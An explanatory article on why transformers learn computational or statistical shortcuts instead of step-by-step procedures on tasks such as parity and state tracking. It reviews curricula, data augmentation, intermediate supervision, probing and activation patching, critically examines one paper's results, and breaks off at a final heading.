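# Training transformers to compute step by step instead of taking shortcuts: curricula, data augmentation and intermediate supervision

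## What counts as step-by-step computation and what counts as a shortcut

Transformers, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from examples. To teach one arithmetic or logic, a developer usually supplies questions with their correct answers and adjusts the network until its outputs match. This training doesn't specify how the network should reach the answers. Sometimes the network learns something close to the procedure people use, such as adding column by column and carrying. Often it learns another method that gives the same answers on familiar questions but can fail on unusual inputs, such as sums with more digits or deductions with more steps.

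Researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts by putting easy training examples before hard ones, adding examples that break a misleading pattern, or training the network on intermediate results as well as answers. It is hard to judge whether such a change worked, because the network can reach the same correct answer step by step or by a shortcut.

### Why the layers run out

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or symbols. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector at one token can pick up what stands at another. A small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to what was already there. In the notation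 of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vectors after layer ℓ are

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ stands for h_(ℓ−1) plus the attention output. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Attention alone carries little information about order, so most transformers also have a positional encoding, a signal that marks where in the sequence each token stands.

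A transformer processes all positions in a layer at once, which makes it fast on parallel hardware. But its number of layers stays the same however long the input is, which makes it poorly suited to procedures of the form s_t = f(s_(t−1), x_t), such as a running total, where each new state depends on the previous state and the next piece of input. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information in a single pass flows only upwards through the layers, so each new state has to sit in a deeper layer than the last, until no layers remain. A twelve-layer network that used one layer per addition could not total a list of twenty numbers.

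One addition per layer is a simplification, since a layer contains many elementary operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper bound on the longest such sequence in one pass. For the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, the bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂T operations on an input of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the input raises this bound by only 20 operations, while a procedure that takes one step per token needs twice as many steps.

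The simplest way around the limit is for the network to write the steps down. Each token it writes is added to its input, so the intermediate result is available from the bottom layer on the next pass. Steps written out before the answer are called a chain of thought, or scratchpad. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds real power on sequential problems.

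The other way is to compress the procedure. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven dependent steps, but adding them in pairs, then repeatedly adding the results in pairs, takes only three rounds. This works because grouping doesn't change the sum. With this kind of halving, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can check) on strings of up to 107 symbols, and that 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. These figures mean that suitable weights exist but, as Mozer and colleagues note, not that training will find them.

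Some procedures are hard to shorten by doing steps in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra processors do not help. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states that no transformer of fixed depth can do the hardest kinds of state tracking, such as following the ball in a shell game, at arbitrary length if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. That they differ is a standard conjecture. Such results concern the general case, so a parallel shortcut may still handle most of the instances that occur in practice.

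### Three ways to find the parity of a bit string

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. The string 10110110 has five ones, so its parity is 1.

Step-by-step computation means producing each intermediate result from the one before it, in the order the procedure requires. For example, a model can find whether a string has an odd number of 1s by keeping a single state bit, starting at 0, and flipping it at every 1. For the string 10110110, the state runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is the answer. A transformer could do this in written tokens or across its layers, as long as each result depends on the previous one. It has only four rules to learn, one for each combination of state and input bit, and even short strings use all of them.

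One can also find the parity of a bit string by counting the ones and taking the remainder after dividing by two. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer needs only one layer for this. Attention spread evenly over the string adds up the ones, and the MLP turns the total into "odd" or "even". This is a computational shortcut, a solution that needs far fewer sequential steps than the procedure it reproduces (their formal definition depends on how slowly depth grows with input length). It may be exactly correct on every length it covers, and it is much faster than flipping a bit a hundred times.

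However, an ordinary MLP in this construction must memorise the right output for each total separately. If the training strings are 100 fair coin flips, all but about two in a thousand have between 35 and 65 ones, and only about four in ten billion have exactly 80. Training therefore doesn't determine the output for a total of 80. Longer strings have the same problem, since an average string of 200 bits has 100 ones, a total that a 100-bit string reaches only when every bit is a one. The shortcut becomes a problem when it relies on quantities, such as rare counts, that training did not cover.

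A model can also skip the procedure altogether by using a statistical shortcut, a rule that predicts the answer from features that merely correlate with it in the training data. For example, suppose nine out of ten strings with parity 1 in a data set happen to end in a 1, and nine out of ten with parity 0 end in a 0. Answering with the last bit then scores 90% on test strings from the same source but 50% on random ones. More data of the same kind would not fix the rule, because it has no connection with parity.

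Liu and colleagues point out that a partly learned computational shortcut can also be a statistical one. It gives the right answer for common totals but is unreliable for rare ones, so its accuracy depends on how the training data covered the count, a variable the original procedure never uses. The next section describes their experiments on parity.

### Changing the training

A curriculum is a planned order of training, usually from easier to harder examples or from more help to less. An arithmetic curriculum might train the network on two-digit sums before three-digit ones. It might also show the written steps at first and gradually remove them, until the network gives the answer directly. Researchers call the result an implicit chain of thought.

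Data augmentation adds modified examples or rebalances the dataset so that a shortcut no longer predicts the answer, or so that rare patterns appear often enough to learn. For addition, the added examples would include sums like 9,999 + 1, in which a carry runs through every column.

Intermediate supervision is any training signal on intermediate results. For 47 + 38, the developer can train the network to write "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1" before the answer. The signal can also apply to hidden states, so that the network writes no extra tokens. For 12 + 7 + 5, an auxiliary loss (a training objective added to the main one) can penalise the network when a small added output fails to predict the running sum, 19, from an intermediate hidden state. Curricula and intermediate supervision can overlap. For example, gradually removing written steps during training is both.

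Intermediate supervision takes two forms. In the first, a person or a program writes the steps in advance and the network learns to reproduce them. During this training, the network predicts each step given the correct earlier steps, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the second, called process supervision, the network produces its own solution, and a person, a program or another model judges or rewards each step. Researchers usually contrast process supervision with outcome supervision, which gives a signal only on the final answer.

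Suppose a network works out 47 + 38 and writes "7 + 8 = 14" but still gives 85 as the final answer. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution because the answer is correct, while process supervision marks the faulty line. Now suppose it writes "47 + 40 = 87, 87 − 2 = 85". A competent judge would accept both steps, but training on given column-by-column steps would push the network away from this solution because it differs from the one in the data. Rewarding the network's own steps allows other valid methods, but the rewards are only as good as the judge.

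### Telling a procedure from a shortcut

Ordinary test questions are in-distribution, meaning the tester draws them in the same way as the training questions. Flipping and counting both get these questions right, so they can't be used to tell the two methods apart. Out-of-distribution questions come from a different source or range, and the most common kind is simply longer or deeper. Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than those in training, and depth generalisation is success on problems that need more steps. For example, in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained on arithmetic problems of up to five steps and tested on problems of six and seven.

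Success on such a test rules out a table of memorised answers, but it does not prove step-by-step computation, since a compressed method can also work somewhat beyond the training range if the network has layers to spare. Failure does not prove that the network took a shortcut, because it may have the right method and still fail at positions that did not appear in training. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that length generalisation is known to depend strongly on positional encoding. Results can also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes the runs split into one cluster that did well and another that did badly,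 so a single run, good or bad, is weak evidence about a training method.

Longer inputs also differ from shorter ones in more than length. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. All reached perfect accuracy, but only those that relied on both attention layers could also sort longer lists almost perfectly. The others could do without the second layer. Part of the reason for the difference is that longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close in value. The networks that failed on longer lists also failed on runs of consecutive integers at short lengths, but the random training lists almost never contained such runs.

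Shifting the input distribution tests for this directly. The tester keeps the length the same and changes the mix of inputs, for example by using 100-bit strings with 80 ones or sums with unusually many carries. Unfamiliar positions then can't explain a drop in accuracy, so the drop points to something the training mix did not cover. To find out what, the tester needs a hypothesis about the cause and a shift that isolates that cause. If accuracy holds up, the model can handle that particular shift, but other rare patterns may still cause failures.

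Behavioural tests can't fully answer the question, so the remaining methods look inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states, such as the parity of the first five bits. If it succeeds, either the hidden states contain information about that property or the probe has learned to compute the answer itself. To check for this, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real property. The difference is usually larger for a simple linear probe than for a complex one.

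Even a clean probe result shows only that the value is present, and Belinkov stresses that the network may never use it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a hidden state can affect behaviour without being decodable by the probe (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026). In parity, if a network counts the ones up to every position and converts each count separately, a probe can find the correct running parity at every position even though the network computed none of these values from the one before. The layer at which each value appears is more informative than its presence. If the network computes step by step across layers, later states should become readable in deeper layers, whereas counting can make them all readable in the same layer.

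Activation patching tests dependence by intervening. The problem that Lin and colleagues use as an illustration is a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, with arithmetic modulo 23, so that results wrap around after 22. The value of c is 1. Changing the first line to a = 6 + 4 makes it 19. The researcher runs the network on both versions and stores the hidden states, then runs the original again with one hidden state, or a small block of them, overwritten by its counterpart from the altered run. If the score for the correct answer falls, the output depends on what that state carries. The measure is the fall as a share of the original score:

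patching effect = (original score − patched score) / original score.

What we can learn from the test depends on how the problem is altered. For example, changing a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 leaves d at 15. Patching hidden states after that step should then have little effect if the network passes on only the value of d, but should still have an effect if it carries the original numbers forward and combines them later.

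What a swap tests also depends on its direction, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). Copying an altered state into the original run tests whether the original state was necessary, while copying an original state into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Restoring one component does nothing if the output needs two together. If either component is enough, breaking one does nothing, so a researcher who only copies altered states into the original run will wrongly dismiss both.

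A swap can also combine hidden states that would never occur together in normal use, or change several correlated quantities at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists both risks. Explanations built this way are seldom complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a set of identified components typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a network's behaviour. The result is also established only for the kind of problem tested, so a researcher who finds a step-by-step flow of information on five-step problems still has to test the network on seven-step problems.

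## Tracking the state of a simple machine

Parity belongs to a large family of tasks in which a machine with finitely many states reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. A lift is another example: its state is the floor it is on, and the symbols are "up" and "down". Theorists call such a machine a semiautomaton. It has a set of states Q, a set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ, and it runs by the rule

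q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t),

where σ_t is the symbol at step t and q_t is the state after that step. In parity, δ flips the state at every 1.

Liu and colleagues, who described the counting shortcut for parity, studied how transformers handle the whole family. Their networks read all T symbols and output all T states. A network with T layers could do this by computing one transition per layer. They define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each length T, whose depth grows more slowly than T. This definition alone would include a giant lookup table, which needs hardly any depth but has an entry for every possible input, or more than 10^30 entries for strings of 100 bits. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the length and the number of states and symbols.

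### How to skip steps

Their first theorem gives a shortcut for every semiautomaton, with depth proportional to the logarithm of T. The network uses what each symbol does to every possible state, so it doesn't need the machine's actual state.

Suppose a lift has floors 0, 1 and 2 and stays where it is when it can't go further. "Up" is the table 0→1, 1→2, 2→2, and "down" is 0→0, 1→0, 2→1. If the input is up, up, down, up, the network merges neighbouring tables in the first round. "Up, up" becomes 0→2, 1→2, 2→2, and "down, up" becomes 0→1, 1→1, 2→2. In the second round it merges these two tables into 0→2, 1→2, 2→2, so the lift ends on floor 2 wherever it started. Each round halves the number of tables, rounding up, so four symbols take two rounds and 100 symbols take seven. This works for any semiautomaton because applying tables in sequence gives the same result however they are grouped.

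Many machines allow a shortcut whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) shows that any finite machine can be broken into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks into primes. Two kinds of part are easy for a transformer. One is a counter that wraps around, like the days of the week, which attention can compute by adding up all the inputs at once. The other is a memory cell that holds the last value written to it, which attention can read by looking up the most recent write. If a machine consists only of these parts, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length, although that number depends on how many states the machine has. Tracking three or four objects as someone shuffles them needs only these parts, but tracking five needs others and is probably beyond any fixed-depth transformer of reasonable size once the sequence is long enough.

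Two layers are enough to track the lift, however many floors there are. The first adds up the moves, and the second finds the last moment at which the lift was at the top or bottom, since nothing before it matters. Liu and colleagues found that some attention heads in trained networks concentrated on the moments when the machine was at a boundary and gave no weight to anything earlier.

### Every state as a label

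To find out whether training produces such shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, among them parity and other wrap-around counters, lifts with four and nine floors, bracket matching, and shuffles of four and five objects. The inputs were random strings of 100 symbols. The loss covered every state along the way:

L = (1/T) · Σ_t log(1/p_t),

where p_t is the probability that the network gives to the correct state at step t.

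For each of the 19 machines, the best of 20 runs predicted over 99% of states correctly on new strings from the same source. Training used at most a few million strings, so the networks could not have memorised the answers. The depth they needed roughly followed the theory. On the nine-floor lift, accuracy rose from 92.2% with one layer to 100% with two. On shuffles of five objects, accuracy was 51.8% with eight layers and first passed 99% with thirteen.

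The best run's result shows how accurate a trained network can be, but not how often training reaches that accuracy. With four layers, the best parity run reached 100% and the median run 80.9%. The measure is also lenient, since a network that gets one state wrong in every string still scores 99%.

These networks received the correct value of every intermediate state during training, which is as much information about the procedure as labels can give. They still learned to cover 100 steps with 16 layers or fewer. The loss measures only whether the state at each position is correct, so a network can do just as well by counting the ones as by computing each state from the one before.

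The network's errors on parity suggest that it was counting. Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer on strings of 40 fair coin flips, again with every state as a label, and tested it on strings of the same length in which the share of ones ranged from 5% to 95%. Its accuracy fell steeply as the share moved away from one half. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state forward, was perfectly accurate at every share.

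Accuracy was also lower for strings whose number of ones was rarer in training, and it fell further for low counts than for high ones. Simple counting wouldn't explain that difference, because low and high totals are equally rare at the end of a string. However, the network must answer at every position, and a count of five is common after ten bits but very unusual after forty. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate counts with positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training made it much more accurate on low counts, which supports this explanation.

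Accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 symbols, both for parity and for bracket matching. Shifting the positions by a random amount of up to 400 let training cover every position in the test, which helped considerably but did not solve the problem. On parity, longer strings also bring totals that never occurred in training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) offers a more general explanation. In its experiments, transformers learned state tracking fairly efficiently at one fixed length but needed much more data to cover several lengths, apparently because they built a separate solution for each. Recurrent networks reused the same step across lengths.

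### When some of the states are missing

Liu and colleagues also hid a random share of the labels. The transformer still did well on parity, but its accuracy on shuffles of five objects dropped considerably as the labels became sparser, while the LSTM's did not. How often a label appears seems to matter more than how much it contains. When every step had a label that gave only one element of the five-object arrangement, the best transformer still reached 99.6% accuracy.

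*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a pretrained language model, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The model was fine-tuned on records of Python sessions in which 64 commands rearrange five values and the session prints the current state at intervals. The printed states are part of the text, so the model can read them and continue from them. As the interval grew from one command to four, the model quickly lost track of the arrangement. DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, learned the task perfectly and generalized to longer sequences.

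*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates four levels of difficulty by what a program does with a variable: setting it once, overwriting it with a new value, updating it from its own value (x = x + 5), or swapping it with another variable. The networks had 275 million parameters and were trained on 8 to 256 such operations, then tested on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the first two levels well at the training lengths but didn't fully learn swaps even there. Transformers with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors that attention compares so that the result depends on the distance between tokens, stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. Those with no positional encoding failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. A recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly on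 everything except swaps.

Much larger models have trouble with the two hardest levels, self-updates and swaps. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on constants and overwriting, but their accuracy on the two hardest levels fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Writing the state down

Liu and colleagues got a transformer to compute parity step by step by including the states in its input as well as its labels. During training, the network read alternating symbols and states (σ₁, q₁, σ₂, q₂, ...) and predicted each state after reading the symbol before it. At test time, it used its own predicted states instead. A network that reads the previous state and the current symbol needs only four rules to compute parity, one for each combination of state and symbol.

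On longer strings, a scratchpad alone brought no improvement. The network could ignore the written states and go on counting the original symbols. So Liu and colleagues added a recency bias, a change to attention that favours nearby tokens. The latest state and the current symbol are always the nearest tokens, so the bias makes the recurrent solution easy to learn. With the scratchpad and the bias, the transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy when the share of ones shifted and on strings of up to 128 symbols. Liu and colleagues didn't expect the bias to help without the scratchpad, because the parity of a string depends as much on its first bit as on its last.

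This solution is slower than the shortcut because the network needs one pass per symbol. It also works only if we know what the state is and can write it in a token or two.

### Adding the rare cases

If a shortcut fails on rare inputs, a developer can also keep the architecture and add more of those inputs to the training data. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the memory cell, one of the two easy parts in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. The strings consist of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must be followed by the bit stored last. In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read 0", the final 0 is the only symbol the network has to predict. A two-layer transformer can perform this task exactly.

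The training strings had 512 symbols, and 80% of the instructions drawn were "ignore", with the rest split evenly between "write" and "read". In these strings, a read usually follows a write within a few instructions. The chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a write is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The main test set raised the share of "ignore" to 98%, which makes that chance more than one in three. A second test set lowered the share to 10%, so most instructions were writes or reads.

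The transformers looked perfect on ordinary strings but made scattered errors on both test sets. The number of errors varied greatly between random seeds, and even between points in the same training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

The errors on crowded strings show that distance isn't the only problem. Liu and colleagues describe two ways attention can fail. It can spread over so many tokens that the right one gets too little weight, or it can concentrate on the wrong write. They tried to prevent the first with an extra loss that penalises spread-out attention. This and other regularisation cut the error rate, in some cases by a factor of ten or more, but never to zero. Some networks with sharper attention then failed in the second way, for instance by attending mainly to the first write in the string.

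Changing the training data worked far better. The same six-layer network, trained on an equal mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% "ignore" instructions, made far fewer errors on all three kinds, and 6 of 25 runs produced no errors in testing. Training longer on the original data or using a larger network brought improvements that were orders of magnitude smaller.

This remedy adds the strings that had been out-of-distribution to the training data, so the network no longer needs to generalise to them. That is fine if the developer knows which cases are rare and can generate them. It doesn't show that the network would handle a fourth kind of string, and 19 of the 25 runs still made some errors on the three kinds they had trained on.

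### Choosing between two shortcuts

The training data can also affect which algorithm a network learns when several would fit. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, with the arrangement after each shuffle as a label. They then looked for traces of four algorithms. A network that applied one shuffle per layer would account for one more shuffle with each layer, while a network that merged shuffles in pairs would double the number each time.

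Probes and activation patching both showed the doubling, and Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any network. Some networks used only pairwise merging, while others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which halves the possible arrangements, and used pairwise merging for the rest. In the early layers of this second group, some attention heads attended mainly to shuffles made of an odd number of swaps. The networks that used only pairwise merging had no such heads.

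Both groups were accurate up to roughly the training length and got worse quickly beyond it, but the purely pairwise networks tended to learn faster and generalise better to longer sequences. Which method a network learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could switch it. Model size made little difference, but pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the purely pairwise method, while those trained from scratch tended to use the odd–even test.

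Li and colleagues then tried to steer the choice with four kinds of extra training:

- They first trained networks to predict the next token in artificial documents whose only "words" were the six shuffles of three objects, with some words more likely to occur together. Networks that started from random weights then always learned the purely pairwise method. Documents of uniformly random shuffles had no such effect.
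- They first trained networks to predict only whether the number of swaps so far was odd or even. This led to the odd–even method, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have avoided it.
- They added an auxiliary loss that made an early layer encode the same odd–even value. This also led consistently to the odd–even method.
- They trained on the first 10 shuffles, then 25, 50 and finally all 100, hoping that the odd–even test would be less useful on short sequences. Two of five networks learned the purely pairwise method and three the other, so the curriculum had no obvious effect.

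The auxiliary loss is the most instructive of these for intermediate supervision. Its target was a correct property of the intermediate state, and the network learned to represent it. But the supervision favoured the algorithm that relies on this property, and that algorithm generalised less well. Results improved somewhat when the same layer also had to retain the original shuffle.

The length curriculum did show that the two groups had separated by the time training reached 25 shuffles. All five networks were then perfect up to that length, but only those that would end up with the purely pairwise method could handle 50. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports a similarly weak result for another easy-to-hard order, which sorted the training examples by sensitivity, the number of steps at which changing a variable could change the final answer.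 Compared with a random order, this made a negligible difference to recurrent networks and to transformers without positional encoding, and it helped transformers with rotary positions only slightly at the training lengths.

### Supervising the hidden states

Scratchpad training teaches a network to write its states as tokens. Some researchers have tried to get a similar benefit without the extra tokens by training the hidden states directly. One approach uses a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly so that its depth can grow with the input. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), for instance, the number of loops equals the number of swaps.

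A loop makes step-by-step computation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes a looped network that gave correct final answers on a state-tracking task even though some of the true intermediate states could not be read from it along the way. *PAR* (2026) therefore gives each loop its own target, the state the machine should have reached by then, and also controls the scale of the vectors passed between loops so that they don't drift. When there are no intermediate labels, it treats the beginning of the input as a shorter problem and uses the network's own predictions for it as targets.

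Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, applied the same idea to an ordinary transformer with six layers. Their method adds a small network g that tries to reconstruct the true state from a hidden state, and penalises the whole model when the reconstruction is wrong. This is the same kind of auxiliary loss as predicting a running sum. In formulas,

L_total = L_task + λ · L_ORION,

L_ORION = the average over supervised layers ℓ and steps t of D(g(h_t^(ℓ)), Φ(S_t)),

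D(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here S_t is the true state after step t, Φ turns it into a vector, and D is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The weight λ sets how much the extra loss counts. In the experiments, several such read-outs, each with its own weight, shared one hidden state, and an exact simulator supplied the true states.

The first task is paper folding. A program folds a square sheet one to four times, a hole is punched through the folded stack, and the network has to list the cells of the original sheet that have a hole. In the second task, one to four operations shift the rows and columns of a grid, and the network has to find where the marked cells end up. Training used sheets and grids of side 4 and 6. The depth test used five to eight operations, the size test used side 8, and the joint test combined both changes. An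 answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

Gokul and Meher compared four conditions, with and without ORION and with either absolute or rotary positions. The scores are shares of correct answers:

| Task and test | Absolute positions | Rotary positions | ORION, absolute positions | ORION, rotary positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, as in training | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.985 |
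| Folding, more operations | 0.021 | 0.651 | 0.026 | 0.667 |
| Folding, larger sheet | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Folding, both | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Grid shifts, as in training | 0.952 | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| Grid shifts, more operations | 0.093 | 0.575 | 0.063 | 0.598 |
| Grid shifts, larger grid | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.306 | 0.308 |
| Grid shifts, both | 0.045 | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.225 |

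The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that rotary positions recover length generalisation (59.8%) and ORION recovers depth generalisation (66.7%). Both figures are depth scores of the combined method, the first on grid shifts and the second on folding. On folding, rotary positions alone raise the depth score by 63 percentage points, while ORION adds half a point with absolute positions and 1.6 points with rotary ones. No condition improves scores much on larger sheets or grids.

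The likely reason is that a program with more operations is also a longer text. With absolute positions, the later operations fall at positions the network never saw in training, and it fails as soon as programs get longer. In a sweep with less training, both networks with absolute positions scored below 5% at five folds, one more than in training, while both with rotary positions scored above 83%. The failure is therefore mostly in reading the extra operations rather than computing them, and supervising the states can't fix that.

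Gokul and Meher also ran five controls to test whether the content of the supervision matters. One trained the model for longer without any extra loss, and the others replaced the true states with random, partly corrupted, swapped or scrambled ones. On the joint grid-shift test, the controls scored between 0.034 and 0.052, against 0.225 for the full method. Nearly all of this gap comes from the position encodings. According to the appendix, all five controls used absolute positions while the full method used rotary ones, and rotary positions with no supervision score 0.224 on the same test. The gap therefore doesn't support the main text's conclusion that the supervision must use the exact states in their original form.

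A fair comparison for the controls is ORION with absolute positions, which scores 0.038. The scrambled control, which keeps all the information about the state but rearranges its coordinates, scores 0.034. According to the appendix, the two match, so the controls don't isolate the effect of exact states.

With ORION, the hidden states moved in smaller and more regular steps from one operation to the next, averaging 0.44 units against 1.18 for the baseline. Gokul and Meher take this as a sign that supervision keeps the computation on track. But regular movement was neither necessary nor sufficient for correct answers. ORION with absolute positions had nearly the same step size, 0.45, and failed the depth test, while rotary positions alone had the largest, 1.36, and nearly matched the full method.

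Two interventions also failed to show that the networks use the supervised information. Removing the part of the final layer from which a probe could read the state did not reduce accuracy, while removing a random part of the same size reduced it by half a percentage point. In 200 attempts to edit the hidden state to match a different program, the network never gave that program's answer, though a flaw in the editing procedure may explain this.

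The evidence for a benefit is better in larger networks. Gokul and Meher compared three sizes, all with rotary positions and five seeds each. ORION made no difference to the folding depth score at 3.5 million parameters and almost none at 11 million, but at 26 million it raised the score from 54.6% to 62.8%, with an improvement in all five seeds. Pretraining with ORION on one task also helped networks adapt to the other task, by 8.5 points in one direction and 3.5 in the reverse, compared with ordinary pretraining. Running the controls with rotary positions at the largest size would show whether these gains depend on the true states or other targets would work as well.

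## Parity of a hidden subset of bits

In the parity tasks so far, every bit counted. A harder version hides which bits matter. The network sees n bits, but the label depends on only k of them, always the same ones. If each bit is +1 or −1, with −1 in the role of a one, the label is the product of the hidden bits:

y = ∏ x_j over all j in S,

where S is the hidden set of positions. The label is −1 when an odd number of the hidden bits are −1.

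Anyone who knows S can compute the label with k − 1 multiplications. The hard part is finding S. With n = 30 and k = 16, there are about 145 million possible sets. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can find the right one from only about n examples. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, fails to find it. This method repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the average error.

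### Why the answers give no direction

Suppose there are eight bits and S = {1, 3, 6, 8}, so the label is x₁x₃x₆x₈. A network that outputs x₁x₃x₆ has found three of the four bits. But multiplying its output by the label cancels the shared bits and leaves x₈, which is +1 as often as −1. The output therefore matches the label half the time, no more often than a guess with no correct bits. The same is true of x₁x₃x₆x₇, whose product with the label is x₇x₈. Among products of bits, only the product of all four bits in S correlates with the label, so finding some of them gives the network no signal to guide it to the rest.

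The gradient has the same problem. With a squared error, the only part of it that depends on the labels is the average of y · ∂f/∂θ, where f is the network's output and θ a weight. The products for the N possible sets are uncorrelated with one another. If G² is the average square of ∂f/∂θ, the squared correlations of ∂f/∂θ with all N products therefore add up to at most G², so a typical one is at most G²/N. For 16 hidden bits among 30, the typical signal is at most G/12,000. Averaging over B random examples adds noise of about G/√B, which is larger than the signal until B reaches roughly 145 million.

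Kim and Suzuki proved a version of this for finite training sets, with k growing in proportion to n. If the number of examples is exponential in n, no method that uses polynomially many slightly inaccurate gradients does noticeably better than always answering 0, halfway between the two labels. If the number of examples is only polynomial, the theorem rules out success only within a certain polynomial number of gradients. The theorem allows the inaccuracies to be adversarial and applies only to networks that process each example separately.

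*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded size need at least on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps to learn the parity of k hidden bits among n. Each further hidden bit would then multiply the training time by about n. For two hidden bits, the bound is only on the order of n steps.

### Two intermediate products

Suppose the training data also contain two intermediate results, x₉ = x₁x₃ and x₁₀ = x₆x₈. The label is x₉x₁₀. If the hidden bits are x₁ = +1, x₃ = −1, x₆ = −1 and x₈ = +1, both intermediate results are −1 and the label is +1. The network must learn three products of two values instead of one product of four.

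Kim and Suzuki's one-layer transformer shows why gradient descent can find a pair of bits. It initially attends equally to all the input bits, so at the position of the first step, attention outputs their average, z = (x₁ + … + x₈)/8. A fixed function φ then maps 0 to −1 and both +1 and −1 to +1. If attention narrows to two bits a and b, weighted equally, the result is φ((a + b)/2) = ab, the product the step requires.

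Near zero, φ(z) is about −1 + cz² for some constant c, so the main term in the gradient for attention to bit j is proportional to the average of target · x_j · z. For the target x₁x₃ and bit 1, target · x_j is x₃, which is one of the eight bits in z, so the average is 1/8. For bit 2, the product is x₁x₂x₃, which correlates with no single bit, so the average is zero. Gradient descent therefore increases attention to bits 1 and 3 rather than the others. With only the final label as a target, the product for bit 1 is x₃x₆x₈, and the average is again zero. Higher-order terms do contain some signal about the correct bits, but it is of order 1/n⁴, compared with 1/n² for a pair.

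The saving grows quickly with k. For 32 hidden bits among 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets. Splitting the product into a tree of pairs gives 31 steps, each with at most 4,371 candidate pairs. But whoever writes these steps must already know S, so the supervision provides information that gradient descent could not extract from the answers.

### What written steps guarantee

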